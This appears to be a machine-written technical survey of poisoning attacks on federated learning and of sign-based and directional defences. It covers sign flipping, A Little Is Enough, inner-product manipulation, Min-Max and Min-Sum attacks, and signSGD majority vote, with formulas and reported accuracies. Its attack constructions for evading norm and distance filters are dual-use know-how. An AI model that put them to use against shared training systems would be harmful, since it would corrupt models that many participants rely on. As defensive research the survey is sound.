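# Sign-based and directional aggregation in federated learning against poisoning that keeps updates at normal size

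## How norm filters work and why an update of normal size can do harm

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate owners keep to themselves. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) coined the name for a scheme in which phones train a shared model on their own text and pictures and send back only the changes to it. By 2021, Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and WeBank's credit-risk models all used federated learning, according to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021).

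The operator of a federated learning system never sees the participants' data and cannot check how they trained, so a participant can send an update meant to damage the model, which researchers call poisoning. The simplest defences measure the size of each update and reject or shrink the large ones. An update of ordinary size can still do harm, so another family of defences, sign-based and directional aggregation, compares the directions of the updates.

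### One round of training

Researchers call the participants clients and the coordinating computer the server. The model is a long list of numbers, its parameters. At the start of a round the server picks some of the clients and sends them the current list, θ. Client k then runs stochastic gradient descent on its own examples: on one small batch after another it works out the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest, and takes a short step the other way. It ends up with a slightly different list, θ_k, and returns the difference u_k = θ_k − θ. This difference is its update. The server averages the n updates and adds the result to the model:

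θ_new = θ + η · (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_n) / n

Here η is a step size that the server sets. Many systems weight the average by the number of examples each client holds. In FedSGD, a simpler version common in experiments, each client sends a single gradient and the server takes the step. The averaging is the aggregation rule, and most defences replace it.

An update is a vector with a direction and a Euclidean length, called its norm. Its sign vector replaces each entry with its sign (+1, 0 or −1). Cosine similarity measures the angle between two updates and runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). Suppose a model has two parameters and the server receives the updates (3, −4), (4, 3) and (−3, 4). All three have norm 5, so a server that measured only length could not tell them apart. But the first two are perpendicular, and the third points in the opposite direction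 to the first, with cosine similarity −1 and every sign reversed.

Honest clients' updates also point in different directions because their data differ. EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits used in many of these experiments, comes from 3,383 writers, each with different handwriting and roughly 100 images. Such data are called heterogeneous, or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), and are normal in federated learning. An unusual update may therefore come from an honest client with unusual data rather than from an attacker.

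### The update that a norm filter stops

A malicious, or Byzantine, client may send any vector, and under plain averaging one such client is enough to control the server's update. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a client who knows the other updates can make the average equal any vector U by sending n·U minus the sum of the others, where n is the number of clients.

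An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy on all kinds of inputs. A backdoor causes errors only on certain inputs. For example, a classifier might label cars with a racing stripe as birds but otherwise work normally. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) plants backdoors with a method called model replacement. The attacker trains a corrupted copy of the shared model, subtracts the original, and multiplies the difference by enough to survive the averaging. With 30 equal clients in the round and η = 1, the multiplier is 30. In the paper, a single attacker brought the shared model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task in one round.

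The multiplier is also what gives the attack away. A server can set a bound M and throw out every longer update, which is norm filtering, or it can shrink the long ones to length M and keep their direction, which is norm clipping:

clipped u = u / max(1, ‖u‖ / M)

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* that an attacker who knows the norm limit M will never exceed it, so discarding updates above M has the same effect as clipping them to M. They tested clipping on EMNIST with 30 clients per round, one of which was malicious and tried to make the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates had norms below 2. A bound of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, while a bound of 5 stopped it only if the server also added a little random noise.

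At a bound of 3, the attacker could still send a longer update than nine in ten honest clients. Clipping worked by limiting how far the attacker could move the model each round. Averaged over 30 clients, the attacker's update contributed a length of at most 0.1 per round, and updates from honest clients, some of whom held correctly labelled 7s from the same writers, could counteract it. In other experiments, clipped updates were still enough to implant a backdoor. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that a bound of 10 left backdoor accuracy at 60 to 70% on three tasks built from Reddit comments. Sun and colleagues had warned that an attacker might do better by crafting the worst update that fits under the bound, but they did not test this.

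### An honest update turned round

The simplest update of normal size that does harm takes no craft at all. Suppose every honest client in a round sends the same update u, and a share b of the clients train honestly, multiply the result by −1 and send that. The vector −u has exactly the norm of u. No norm filter can reject it without rejecting the honest updates too, and clipping treats both alike. The average becomes

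(1 − b) · u + b · (−u) = (1 − 2b) · u

When 20% of clients flip the sign of their updates, the model moves in the right direction but only 60% as far as it should. With 40% flipping it moves 20% as far, and it stops only at 50%. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, work out the general case, in which the attackers send −ε times the honest mean. The average reverses only when ε exceeds the ratio of honest to malicious clients. With 20% of clients malicious, the attackers would have to send updates more than four times the honest norm, and a sensible clipping bound catches those. So clipping helps even here, and the remaining harm is mild, since the server could undo it with a step size two-thirds larger.

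An update that passes the norm filter may therefore do great damage or little, depending on how closely honest clients' updates agree and on the aggregation rule.

Agreement first. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 20 clients of whom five were malicious. Under FedSGD, where the flip is exact, the formula predicts half the normal step. Accuracy with plain averaging fell from 82.35% to 57.62%, which looks like more than a halved step ought to cost. A likely reason is that each attacker reverses a gradient from its own batch. That halves the signal the clients have in common but leaves the random differences between batches at full strength. With strongly heterogeneous data the same attack took accuracy from 81.15% to 26.48%. In that split every client lacks some classes entirely, so for a class held mostly by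 attackers there are few honest updates to cancel the reversed ones. (Under ordinary federated averaging the same attack drove accuracy to 10%, pure guessing, but there the attackers reversed each of 50 local steps and the norm of the result need not have stayed normal.)

Two standard replacements for the average compare updates with one another instead of with a fixed bound. The coordinate-wise median, which Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, takes the middle value of the clients' entries for each parameter. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, adds up each update's squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of clients and f is the number of malicious clients to tolerate, and adopts the update with the smallest total. Practitioners often prefer Multi-Krum, which averages several updates chosen this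 way, although Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues first proved it robust only in 2026, in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

When honest updates agree perfectly, both rules return u and the flip achieves nothing. Real updates disagree, and then the picture changes. These are the accuracies (in percent) that Li and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 under FedSGD, with data split evenly at random and a quarter of the clients malicious:

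| Aggregation rule | No attack | Each attacker flips its own update | All attackers send the honest mean, reversed, at half length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 82.35 | 57.62 | 81.22 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 78.78 | 68.76 | 44.42 |
| Krum | 67.47 | 65.24 | 58.17 |

The last column shows an attack called inner product manipulation. Its updates are half as long as the honest mean, so they pass any upper bound on the norm that honest updates pass. They are nearly harmless against plain averaging, since the average still equals 62.5% of the honest mean. The attack does most harm to a defended system, with a loss of 34 points against the median. For each parameter, the five malicious updates contribute the same value on the wrong side of zero, which shifts the median. Because these values are small, they lie close to the honest ones, so Krum's distances also separate them poorly.

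Krum's guarantee requires the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient to be smaller than the gradient's norm by a certain factor, which is about 11.6 for 20 clients and five attackers. Larger batches help to meet this condition, but heterogeneous data make it harder to meet. When the typical distance exceeds the gradient's norm, a malicious update can lie among the honest ones and still point against the true gradient. Later attacks are designed to stay within this spread. Yin and colleagues had already noted in 2018 that malicious messages of moderate size are hard to detect and can still reduce accuracy considerably.

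"Magnitude-invariant attack" is a convenient description, though not an established name, for any poisoning that works through direction or signs while the norm stays in the honest range. Papers use terms such as sign flipping, inner product manipulation and norm-bounded backdoors. *FedSV* (2025), which uses the first term, notes that the flip leaves magnitudes unchanged. The strongest untargeted attack of Shejwalkar and colleagues, projected gradient ascent, also belongs in this category. It trains the model to make more errors on honest data, then scales the resulting update using the average honest norm as a reference.

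### Who the attacker is supposed to be

Most papers in the field assume that malicious clients are a minority, but that they collude, know the aggregation rule, and see honest clients' updates before sending their own. Blanchard and colleagues and Yin and colleagues assume all of this because they want guarantees for the worst case. Sign flipping, however, requires neither collusion nor knowledge of anyone else's update, and *XFED* (2026) presents a more elaborate attack that also works without collusion. A common intermediate assumption is that the attacker sees only what the compromised clients would honestly have sent, and uses it to estimate the other clients' updates.

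The size of the malicious minority matters more. Attack experiments usually assume that 20 to 50% of clients are malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of them at Google, object that a quarter of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would be 250 million phones. The attacker would have to buy devices at about $25 each and break into their software, or rent or build a botnet and hide it from the phones' security checks, and anyone able to do that has more profitable uses for it. The researchers put the practical limit at 0.01% of clients for model poisoning, where the attacker writes the update directly, and at 0.1% for data poisoning, where the attacker can only tamper with a client's training examples.

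If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server samples 50 clients a round, about one round in 200 includes an attacker. At that share, plain averaging lost less than four points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 (86.6% to 82.9%), even though nothing limited the size of the malicious updates. For FEMNIST, a federated handwriting set, the paper reports a loss of ten points in its introduction but about two in its results, so the loss without a defence is uncertain. With norm clipping, the loss stayed below one point for up to 1% malicious clients, and the authors conclude that clipping is enough for production systems with many clients.

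Data poisoning also looks weak in newer work. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), an experiment on federated fine-tuning, malicious clients relabelled 64.3% of all training images of circles as donuts, but the model trained with plain averaging misclassified only 12.6% of test circles after 50 rounds.

The case against worrying, however, relies on ceilings for the share of malicious clients that come from published surveys and conversations with practitioners, not from a count of compromised clients. These ceilings also assume that the operator keeps fake accounts out, and they concern untargeted attacks. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached 50% backdoor accuracy with eight malicious participants, or 0.01%, which equals the supposed ceiling. That attack relied on scaled-up updates, which clipping would shrink, and Sun and colleagues found that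 their backdoors weakened when attackers made up less than 1% of clients. Neither result shows what a patient attacker with normal-sized updates could do at such small shares.

Federations of institutions, unlike those of phones, have at most a hundred or so members, all of which take part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning there impractical, because an attacker would have to break into a professionally run bank or hospital and stay inside, or a member would have to breach its contract and risk prosecution. This argument about incentives may well be right, but such a federation lacks the protection of size. An attacker who could not compromise 20% of a billion phones would need only two hospitals to control 20% of a ten-hospital consortium.

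## Little Is Enough and Min-Max: attacks that stay within the spread of honest updates

A flipped update has a normal length but may be far from the other updates, so a rule that compares updates might reject it. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that avoids this problem. Honest updates differ from one another in every entry, and the malicious clients shift each entry by an amount small enough to stay within that normal variation.

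### Hiding in the standard deviation

For parameter j, let μ_j be the mean of the honest entries and σ_j their standard deviation. All the malicious clients send the same vector m, with entries

m_j = μ_j − z · σ_j

where z is one number for the whole vector, typically between 0.2 and 1.5. The original paper adds z · σ_j instead of subtracting it, which hides equally well because the honest entries spread in both directions. The form with the minus sign appears in Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*, the paper that introduced a defence called SignGuard. If all clients draw their data from the same distribution, the attacker can estimate μ and σ from the malicious clients' own honest updates.

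The maximum z depends on how many clients the attacker controls. Suppose 24 of 50 are malicious and the server takes the coordinate-wise median. A majority is 26, so the attacker needs two honest clients whose values lie further out than the malicious value. Baruch and colleagues assume that honest values follow a normal distribution and set z to the point beyond which two in 50 of them fall, which is 1.75. Xu and colleagues' version counts the two among the 26 honest clients only, which gives about 1.43. With fewer malicious clients, more honest values have to lie beyond theirs, so z must be smaller. For 10 malicious clients among 50, Xu and colleagues' version gives about 0.25.

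The same vector also defeats Krum, the rule that selects the update closest to its neighbours. Each honest update deviates randomly in every parameter, and across a million parameters these deviations add up to a large distance from the other updates. The malicious vector deviates only by the fixed shift, and its copies are at distance zero from one another.

### Norm, angle and signs in a worked example

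Suppose every parameter has standard deviation 1 among honest clients, and the honest mean is +0.1 for half of the parameters and −0.1 for the other half. With z = 0.3, the malicious entries are 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 for the first half and −0.1 − 0.3 = −0.4 for the second.

If the model has many parameters and the honest deviations are independent, we can calculate lengths and angles from averages over the parameters. An honest update has mean square 0.1² + 1² = 1.01 per parameter. The malicious vector's mean square is (0.2² + 0.4²)/2 = 0.10, so its norm is √(0.10/1.01), or about 0.31, of an honest norm. The inner product with the true mean, per parameter, is 0.01 for an honest update and (0.1 × (−0.2) + (−0.1) × (−0.4))/2 = 0.01 for the malicious one. Dividing by the norms gives the cosines in the table, which also has a column for z = 1.

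| | Honest update | Malicious, z = 0.3 | Malicious, z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm, relative to an honest update | 1 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity with the true mean | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Distance from an honest update, relative to the distance between two honest ones | 1 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Share of positive entries | about half | none | none |

With z = 0.3, the malicious update stays under any upper limit on the norm and makes a smaller angle with the true mean than an honest update does. Only a strict lower limit on the norm would stop it, but SignGuard's is only a tenth of the round's median norm. With z = 1, the malicious update matches an honest one in norm, angle and distance. In both columns, every entry of the malicious update is negative, while about half the entries of an honest update are positive, so a server that counted signs could pick out the malicious vectors immediately.

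An update with a better angle than the honest ones can still do harm because the malicious clients all deviate in the same way, downwards in every parameter, and do so again in the next round. Honest deviations are random and largely cancel between clients and between rounds. The attack involves no planning beyond the current round, which *PoisonedFL* (2024) describes as one of the main weaknesses of earlier attacks and sets out to change.

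A defence such as the median can do worse than plain averaging. In an example with 50 clients, 10 are malicious and all send −0.2 for a parameter whose honest mean is +0.1. About 15 of the 40 honest values fall below −0.2. Together with the ten malicious values, they make up half of the total, so the median lands close to −0.2 and the parameter moves the wrong way. Plain averaging gives 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × (−0.2) = +0.04, which is too small but has the right sign.

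Xu and colleagues confirmed that the effect on signs also occurs in real training. They trained a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and a larger one on CIFAR-10, without any attack, and computed what the formula would have produced at each step. Standard deviations exceeded means often enough for a small z to turn many positive entries negative. But whether counting signs can expose an attack depends on the direction of the shift. An attacker who reversed the honest mean in the worked example would send a vector with exactly half of its entries positive, which a sign count would not detect. Measuring its angle would detect it, since its cosine similarity with the true mean is −1. Xu and colleagues warn that sign counts may not be enough against reversed gradients when honest signs are evenly balanced.

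They also state a proposition about how close the malicious update is to the honest average. If the data is IID, the variance of honest gradients has an upper bound, and z is small enough, then some honest client's update is farther from that average in expected squared distance than the malicious update is, and some honest client's update has a lower cosine similarity with it than the malicious update does.

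The published proof of the first claim compares upper bounds on the two distances, which does not establish which distance is larger. A shorter argument uses the definition of a standard deviation: the squared distance of the malicious update from the average equals z² times the mean squared distance of the honest updates. For any z below 1, it is smaller than that mean, so at least one honest update must lie farther from the average. This argument does not require IID data, only an attacker who knows the true mean and standard deviations. The proof of the second claim is less satisfactory because it relies on the malicious update being longer than some honest one, which requires z to be large enough rather than small. In the worked example, the claim instead holds because the malicious update has the same component along the mean as an honest update and a smaller component perpendicular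 to it.

### The original experiments

Baruch and colleagues used 51 clients that held random shares of the same data, so honest updates agreed about as closely as they can in practice. Besides Krum, they tested the trimmed mean and Bulyan. The trimmed mean discards the most extreme values for each parameter and averages the rest. Bulyan selects a set of updates with Krum and then takes a trimmed mean of that set.

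In Little Is Enough, the CIFAR-10 network reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. With a fifth of the clients malicious and z = 1, Krum lost 66% of that accuracy, Bulyan 52%, the trimmed mean 45% and plain averaging only 28%. Krum lost a third of its accuracy even with 5% of the clients malicious. Averaging also performed best on MNIST with 12 malicious clients and z = 1.5. Little Is Enough attributes this to dilution, since 24% of clients each shifting by 1.5 standard deviations move the average by only 0.36 standard deviations.

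Small shifts can lower accuracy substantially if they reach the model at full size. When the researchers moved every client's parameters by half a standard deviation, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 89.0% on MNIST and from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10. They attribute the larger drop on CIFAR-10 to the harder task, on which honest clients disagree more and so leave more room for an attack.

Plain averaging is not a safe fallback, because one oversized update can control the result. Clipping the norms before averaging would limit such an update, but the paper did not test this. Xu and colleagues later tested it with a larger network and z = 0.3. With clipping alone, CIFAR-10 accuracy was about 46%, compared with 93% without an attack. This is expected from the worked example, where the malicious update is the shortest in the round, so clipping shortens only the honest ones.

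The 2019 preprint's formula allows a z of about 0.6 against the trimmed mean when 12 of 51 clients are malicious, but the experiments used 1 and 1.5, which suit an attacker who controls nearly half of the clients. The larger values are defensible for Bulyan, because its first stage discards honest updates and can leave the malicious ones close to half of the selected set. For the trimmed mean, the tested updates lay near or beyond the edge of the honest spread, so the reported loss may overstate the damage from an update well inside it.

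The attack can also plant backdoors. The attacker trains a model on the backdoor task, penalizing each parameter's distance from the honest mean in standard deviations, and then clips every entry to the permitted range. With z = 0.2, Baruch and colleagues taught the shared model to read any image with a bright square in one corner as class 0. Under Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean, the backdoor worked on at least 99.9% of marked MNIST images, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one point. On CIFAR-10 it worked on 81 to 95% of marked images, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 4 to 8 points. Under plain averaging it worked on only 36.9% of marked MNIST images and 7.3% of marked CIFAR-10 images, but this was because the shift was small. With z = 1 and more weight on the backdoor, it worked on 100% of marked MNIST images under averaging.

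The attack in *A Little Is Enough* (NeurIPS 2019) works where honest updates lie too far apart for Krum's guarantee to hold. In the conference's published reviews, one reviewer played devil's advocate and asked whether the paper's message was a tautology, since it amounts to saying that defences fail outside their own assumptions. The objection has some merit, but the published abstract reports that the variance between clients is high enough for the attack even on MNIST, one of the easiest datasets in the field, so the guarantee offers an operator little protection.

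### The same idea under a distance limit

Little Is Enough is one member of a family. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes it and inner-product manipulation, the half-length reversal that hurt the median so badly in Li and colleagues' tests, as a single formula:

m = honest mean + ζ · a

Here a is a harmful direction and ζ sets how far the attacker moves in that direction. If a is minus the vector of standard deviations, the attack is Little Is Enough. If a is minus the honest mean, the attacker sends (1 − ζ) times the mean. With ζ = 1.1, that vector points opposite to the mean and is a tenth as long.

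Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) introduced inner-product manipulation in *Fall of Empires*. They noticed that the guarantees for Krum and the median limit the distance between the server's result and the true gradient, whereas training requires the two to have a non-negative inner product. When the true gradient is short, a result can be close to it and still point the wrong way. Their smallest example has three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with mean 0.1, and two malicious ones, −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1, which has the opposite sign to the honest mean. The malicious values don't need to be that large, since −0.2 and −0.15 would give the same median.

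Xie and colleagues prove that malicious clients can reverse the median when they make up just under half of all clients and every entry of the true gradient is small enough relative to its standard deviation. With 12 malicious clients out of 25, each entry must be below about 0.29 standard deviations. In the worked example above, it is 0.1. Their theorem for Krum is less practical because it requires more than 884 honest clients when the reversed vector is a tenth as long as the mean. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, however, 11 malicious clients out of 25 made training with Krum fail.

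Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, turned the choice of ζ into an optimisation problem. They fix the direction a and look for the largest step that keeps the malicious update within a limit set by the honest ones. Their Min-Max attack uses the greatest distance between any two honest updates u_i and u_j:

max_i ‖m − u_i‖ ≤ max_{i,j} ‖u_i − u_j‖

Min-Sum replaces this with a limit on the sum of squared distances, which may not exceed the corresponding sum for the most outlying honest update:

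Σ_i ‖m − u_i‖² ≤ max_i Σ_j ‖u_i − u_j‖²

Neither attack requires knowledge of the aggregation rule. A vector that stays among the honest updates also has a norm similar to theirs, according to the paper, so a norm filter adds little protection.

In the worked example, the squared distance per parameter is 1 + 1 = 2 between two honest updates and 1 + ζ² between the malicious update and an honest one. Both limits therefore permit ζ of about 1, roughly four times the 0.25 that the median-based formula allows for 10 malicious clients among 50. The right-hand column of the table shows this case, where norm and angle match exactly. On real data, some honest updates lie much farther out than others, so the most distant pair sets the limit for Min-Max and gives it more room than Min-Sum.

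Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested the attacks on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, a fifth of them malicious, against attackers who knew neither the rule nor the honest clients' updates. The last three columns give the accuracy lost, in percentage points:

| Aggregation rule | Accuracy without attack (%) | Little Is Enough | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5 | 18.1 | 13.7 | 30.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6 | 19.7 | 31.7 | 30.4 |
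| Bulyan | 66.9 | 30.0 | 40.6 | 41.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7 | 19.4 | 38.7 | 27.9 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 65.5 | 19.7 | 34.1 | 39.5 |

Min-Sum's tighter limit helps it against Krum, where the attack works only if Krum selects the malicious update. Min-Max's longer step does more damage against the trimmed mean. Little Is Enough performs poorly partly because z was calculated from the number of clients, as its formula prescribes, which gave a much smaller shift than Baruch and colleagues had used. On the Purchase shopping dataset, the shift was so small that it raised Krum's accuracy by 17.7 points, apparently because a little noise helped the model generalise.

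On CIFAR-10, attackers gained little from seeing the honest updates. Min-Sum lowered accuracy under the median by 39.6 points with that knowledge and 39.5 without it. The direction of the shift mattered far more. When the attackers knew that the server used Multi-Krum, shifting by standard deviations lowered accuracy by 36.8 points, while reversing the mean lowered it by only 14.2. On Purchase, the reversed mean was the most harmful direction against every rule in that comparison. A sign count that catches the standard-deviation shift may therefore face the reversed mean on another dataset.

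One of the tested defences, adaptive federated averaging, already filtered updates by angle. It compares each update with a weighted average of the round's updates and discards those whose cosine similarity falls outside a certain range. On MNIST, Min-Max and Min-Sum reduced its accuracy by less than two percentage points. On FEMNIST, where each client has one person's handwriting, Min-Max reduced its accuracy by 74 points from 84.6%. Such clients differ so much that an angle filter has to accept a wide range of updates, and the attack exploits the full range.

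These figures come from experiments in which every malicious client took part in every round, except on FEMNIST, where the server drew 60 of 3,400 clients each round. When the server instead drew 10 of the 50 CIFAR-10 clients each round, the loss from Min-Max against the trimmed mean fell from 38.7 points to 6.5. Many rounds then included too few malicious clients to have much effect.

### Wrong labels, and the end of training

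An attacker may not have to write the update directly. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) considers an attacker who can only change the labels of existing training examples. In each round, the attacker picks the label changes that minimize the inner product between the resulting gradient and the honest one. This is inner-product manipulation with much less control over the update. Changing 5% of all labels could lower accuracy or make training unstable. Against the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, the attack came close to matching Little Is Enough.

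El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also compared gradient sizes and reported that the attack gets past typical norm-based thresholds. Their formulas suggest why. In the simplest classifier they study, one example contributes (p − t) · x to the gradient, where x is the example's features, p is the model's predicted probabilities and t is a vector with a 1 for the labelled class. The length of p − t is at most √2 whatever the label, so a false label cannot make the update arbitrarily large. The attacker still needs a lot of information, since the study assumes read access to the model and the honest gradients.

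Che, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CHG*, argue that checks on size and distance fail towards the end of training, which they call late-stage failure. They assume that the norms of all updates shrink towards zero as the model converges, that honest updates become random fluctuations around zero, and that malicious clients keep their updates equally small. The absolute differences between honest and malicious updates then vanish. An attacker could behave honestly until that point, building a good reputation if the server tracks reputations, and then attack. In their example, a fifth of the clients mislabelled images, for instance labelling cats as dogs. Multi-Krum resisted the attack for about 20 rounds, but over the next 30 the attack succeeded 42% of the time on average.

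The argument is too broad. If every update shrinks by the same factor, Krum's ranking of the updates, their angles and their relative norms all stay the same. Malicious updates also do not shrink by themselves. For an example that the model already classifies correctly, p − t is close to zero with the true label and close to its maximum length with a false one. An attacker's update based on false labels would therefore tend to stand out more as training went on, unless he scaled it down.

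In 2019, Xie and colleagues gave a better explanation of why aggregation is vulnerable near convergence. The true gradient approaches zero, but the random differences between clients' batches remain. The mean therefore becomes small relative to the standard deviation, so an attacker can reverse the median and change many signs with a small z. Relative measures do not solve this, because the honest updates themselves agree less about the direction.

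A fixed bound on update norms fails when honest norms shrink. If honest norms fell to 0.2 and the server kept the bound of 3 that Sun and colleagues used, an attacker could send an update 15 times as long as an honest one. A server can prevent this by tying the bound to each round's median norm.

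## signSGD with majority vote: counting signs and ignoring size

A server that discards the size of every entry before combining updates does not need to bound their norms. *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient and Fault Tolerant* (Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) describes such a rule for machines that train one model in a data centre. Each machine sends only the direction in which each parameter should move, and the server moves the parameter in the direction that most machines sent. The rule reduces communication and limits a faulty or malicious machine to one vote per parameter.

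### One bit per parameter

A round of signSGD with majority vote has four steps:

1. Each client computes the gradient of the error on a batch of its own examples.
2. It sends the server the gradient's sign vector, one bit per parameter.
3. For each parameter, the server adds up the signs and returns the sign of the total, V.
4. Every client moves its copy of the model by a fixed step against that sign: θ_new = θ − η · V.

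A gradient entry normally takes 32 bits and its sign takes one, so clients send 32 times less data than in FedSGD. The server's reply is just as short. In most of their experiments, Bernstein and colleagues had each client send the signs of its momentum, a running average of its recent gradients that is less noisy than a single gradient.

*Election Coding for Distributed Learning* (2019) summarizes the method for a single parameter, which is enough because the vote works the same way for every parameter. Suppose five clients compute the entries 0.3, 0.1, 0.4, −0.2 and −900, and the last client is malicious. Plain averaging gives about −180, almost entirely because of the malicious entry. In the vote, three plus signs beat two minus signs, and −900 counts as much as −0.2. Multiplying an update by a positive number never changes its signs, so a client gains nothing by scaling. An attacker also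 can't lengthen the step, because every parameter moves by η whichever sign wins, except in a tie.

An attacker can therefore choose only signs. To first order, one round changes the model's error by

−η · Σ |g_j| + 2η · Σ_wrong |g_j|

where g_j is the true gradient's entry for parameter j and the second sum covers only the parameters on which the vote went wrong. Every wrong outcome raises the error, and an extra vote for the wrong sign never makes a wrong outcome less likely. The most harmful vote in a single round is thus the opposite of the true gradient's sign for every parameter. Mengoli, Moll and colleagues (2025), in *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote*, state this as a theorem. It concerns general accuracy and looks no further than the current round, so an attacker who wants a backdoor, or who plans ahead, may prefer other votes.

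The Little Is Enough vector in the worked example has only negative entries, which is the wrong sign for half of the parameters and the right sign for the other half. Inner-product manipulation reverses the honest mean, so an attacker who knows the true mean can vote for the wrong sign on every parameter, regardless of the vector's length.

### Attackers who vote blind

The 2018 guarantee covers a weak attacker, which Bernstein and colleagues call a blind multiplicative adversary. The attacker computes an honest gradient and multiplies each entry by a number it chose before seeing the gradient. The guarantee therefore covers clients that rescale their updates, randomise the signs or flip them all, but not clients that know the true gradient or share information with one another.

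Let M be the number of clients, α the malicious share, and p the chance that an honest client gets the sign of a given parameter right. Honest clients are sometimes wrong because a batch is a random sample. If the noise is symmetric with a single peak, p is at least 1/2, so a blind attacker does most harm by flipping its sign. The flipped sign is still right with probability 1 − p. The expected number of correct votes is

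(1 − α)M · p + αM · (1 − p) = M/2 + (1 − 2α) · M · (p − 1/2)

For any p above 1/2, this is more than half of the votes as long as attackers are a minority. The expected lead grows in proportion to M, while its random variation grows only with √M, so extra clients make the vote more reliable. Bernstein and colleagues turn this into a bound for each parameter:

P(vote goes wrong) ≤ 1 / ((1 − 2α) · √M · S)

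S is the signal-to-noise ratio, the size of the true gradient's entry divided by the standard deviation of a client's estimate of it.

The bound is loose. In the worked example from the previous section, S is 0.1. With 50 clients, a fifth of them malicious, the formula gives 2.4, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound falls below one half only with more than 1,100 clients. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the chance of a wrong outcome with 50 clients, calculated directly, is about 37%, which is not much better than chance.

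From the bound for one parameter, the researchers derive a guarantee for the whole of training. After K rounds in which each client has processed N = K² examples,

(average of ‖g‖₁)² ≤ (4/√N) · [ ‖σ‖₁ / ((1 − 2α)√M) + √(‖L‖₁ · (f₀ − f*)) ]²

The left side is the sum of the absolute entries of the true gradient, averaged over the rounds, which must become small for training to settle. On the right, ‖σ‖₁ is the noise summed over all parameters, ‖L‖₁ is the summed curvature of the error, and f₀ − f* is the starting error minus its lower limit. The malicious share α appears only in the factor 1 − 2α, which has the same effect in the formula as reducing the number of clients. A federation of 100 clients in which 40 flip their signs has the same guarantee as one with four clients, all honest, because 1 − 2α is 0.2 and 0.2² × 100 = 4.

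The theorem requires each client's batch to be as large as the number of rounds. Training for 10,000 rounds would require 10,000 examples per client in every round, but a writer in EMNIST has about 100. Bernstein and colleagues also prove convergence for single-example batches when there are no attackers, and leave the case of single-example batches with attackers to future work. Both results assume that every honest client estimates the same true gradient, so neither applies to heterogeneous data.

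Seven machines trained ResNet-50, a large image classifier, on ImageNet photographs while up to three of them flipped every sign. With three flipping, the model still learned, but training was slightly unstable until the researchers lowered the learning rate. On CIFAR-10, also with seven clients, they compared the vote with Multi-Krum, set to tolerate two attackers, the most it allows with seven clients. The attackers multiplied their gradients by −10, or by 10 with random signs. With more than two attackers, Multi-Krum failed completely, while the vote lost accuracy gradually.

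That comparison favours the vote, because Multi-Krum has no guarantee beyond its limit and norm clipping works well against updates that are ten times too long. The ImageNet result is more impressive, but it also depends on the attackers being blind.

### Attackers who know the right answer

Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who cooperate could control the vote. Suppose that 30 of 100 clients are malicious and that each client computes the correct sign with probability p = 0.6. The 70 honest clients cast 42 correct votes on average. If the attackers flip their own signs, an average of 12 vote correctly because the sign they computed was wrong, and the correct sign wins with 54 votes. (*FeedSign* (2025), a method for fine-tuning large models with one-bit votes, has the same expected count for clients that reverse their own signs.) If the attackers know the true sign, they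 can all vote against it, and the correct sign loses with 42 votes.

The ImageNet test with three flippers among seven machines would change in the same way. If the attackers know the true sign, the vote is right only when all four honest machines are right. For p = 0.75, that happens in 32% of votes, compared with 59% right against blind flippers.

Mengoli and colleagues analyse the strong attackers. Their malicious clients know the true gradient, see every honest update and coordinate their votes. By the argument above, they all send the wrong sign for every parameter, so honest clients have to supply a majority of all votes by themselves. On average they do so if (1 − α) · p > 1/2, which gives

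α < 1 − 1/(2p)

The table applies this formula. Its second column gives the signal-to-noise ratio an honest client would need to reach each p if the noise were normally distributed.

| Honest client's chance p of a correct sign | Signal-to-noise ratio S | Malicious share must be below | Attackers tolerated among 50 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0.10 | 7% | 3 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 17% | 8 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 33% | 16 |
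| 0.90 | 1.28 | 44% | 22 |

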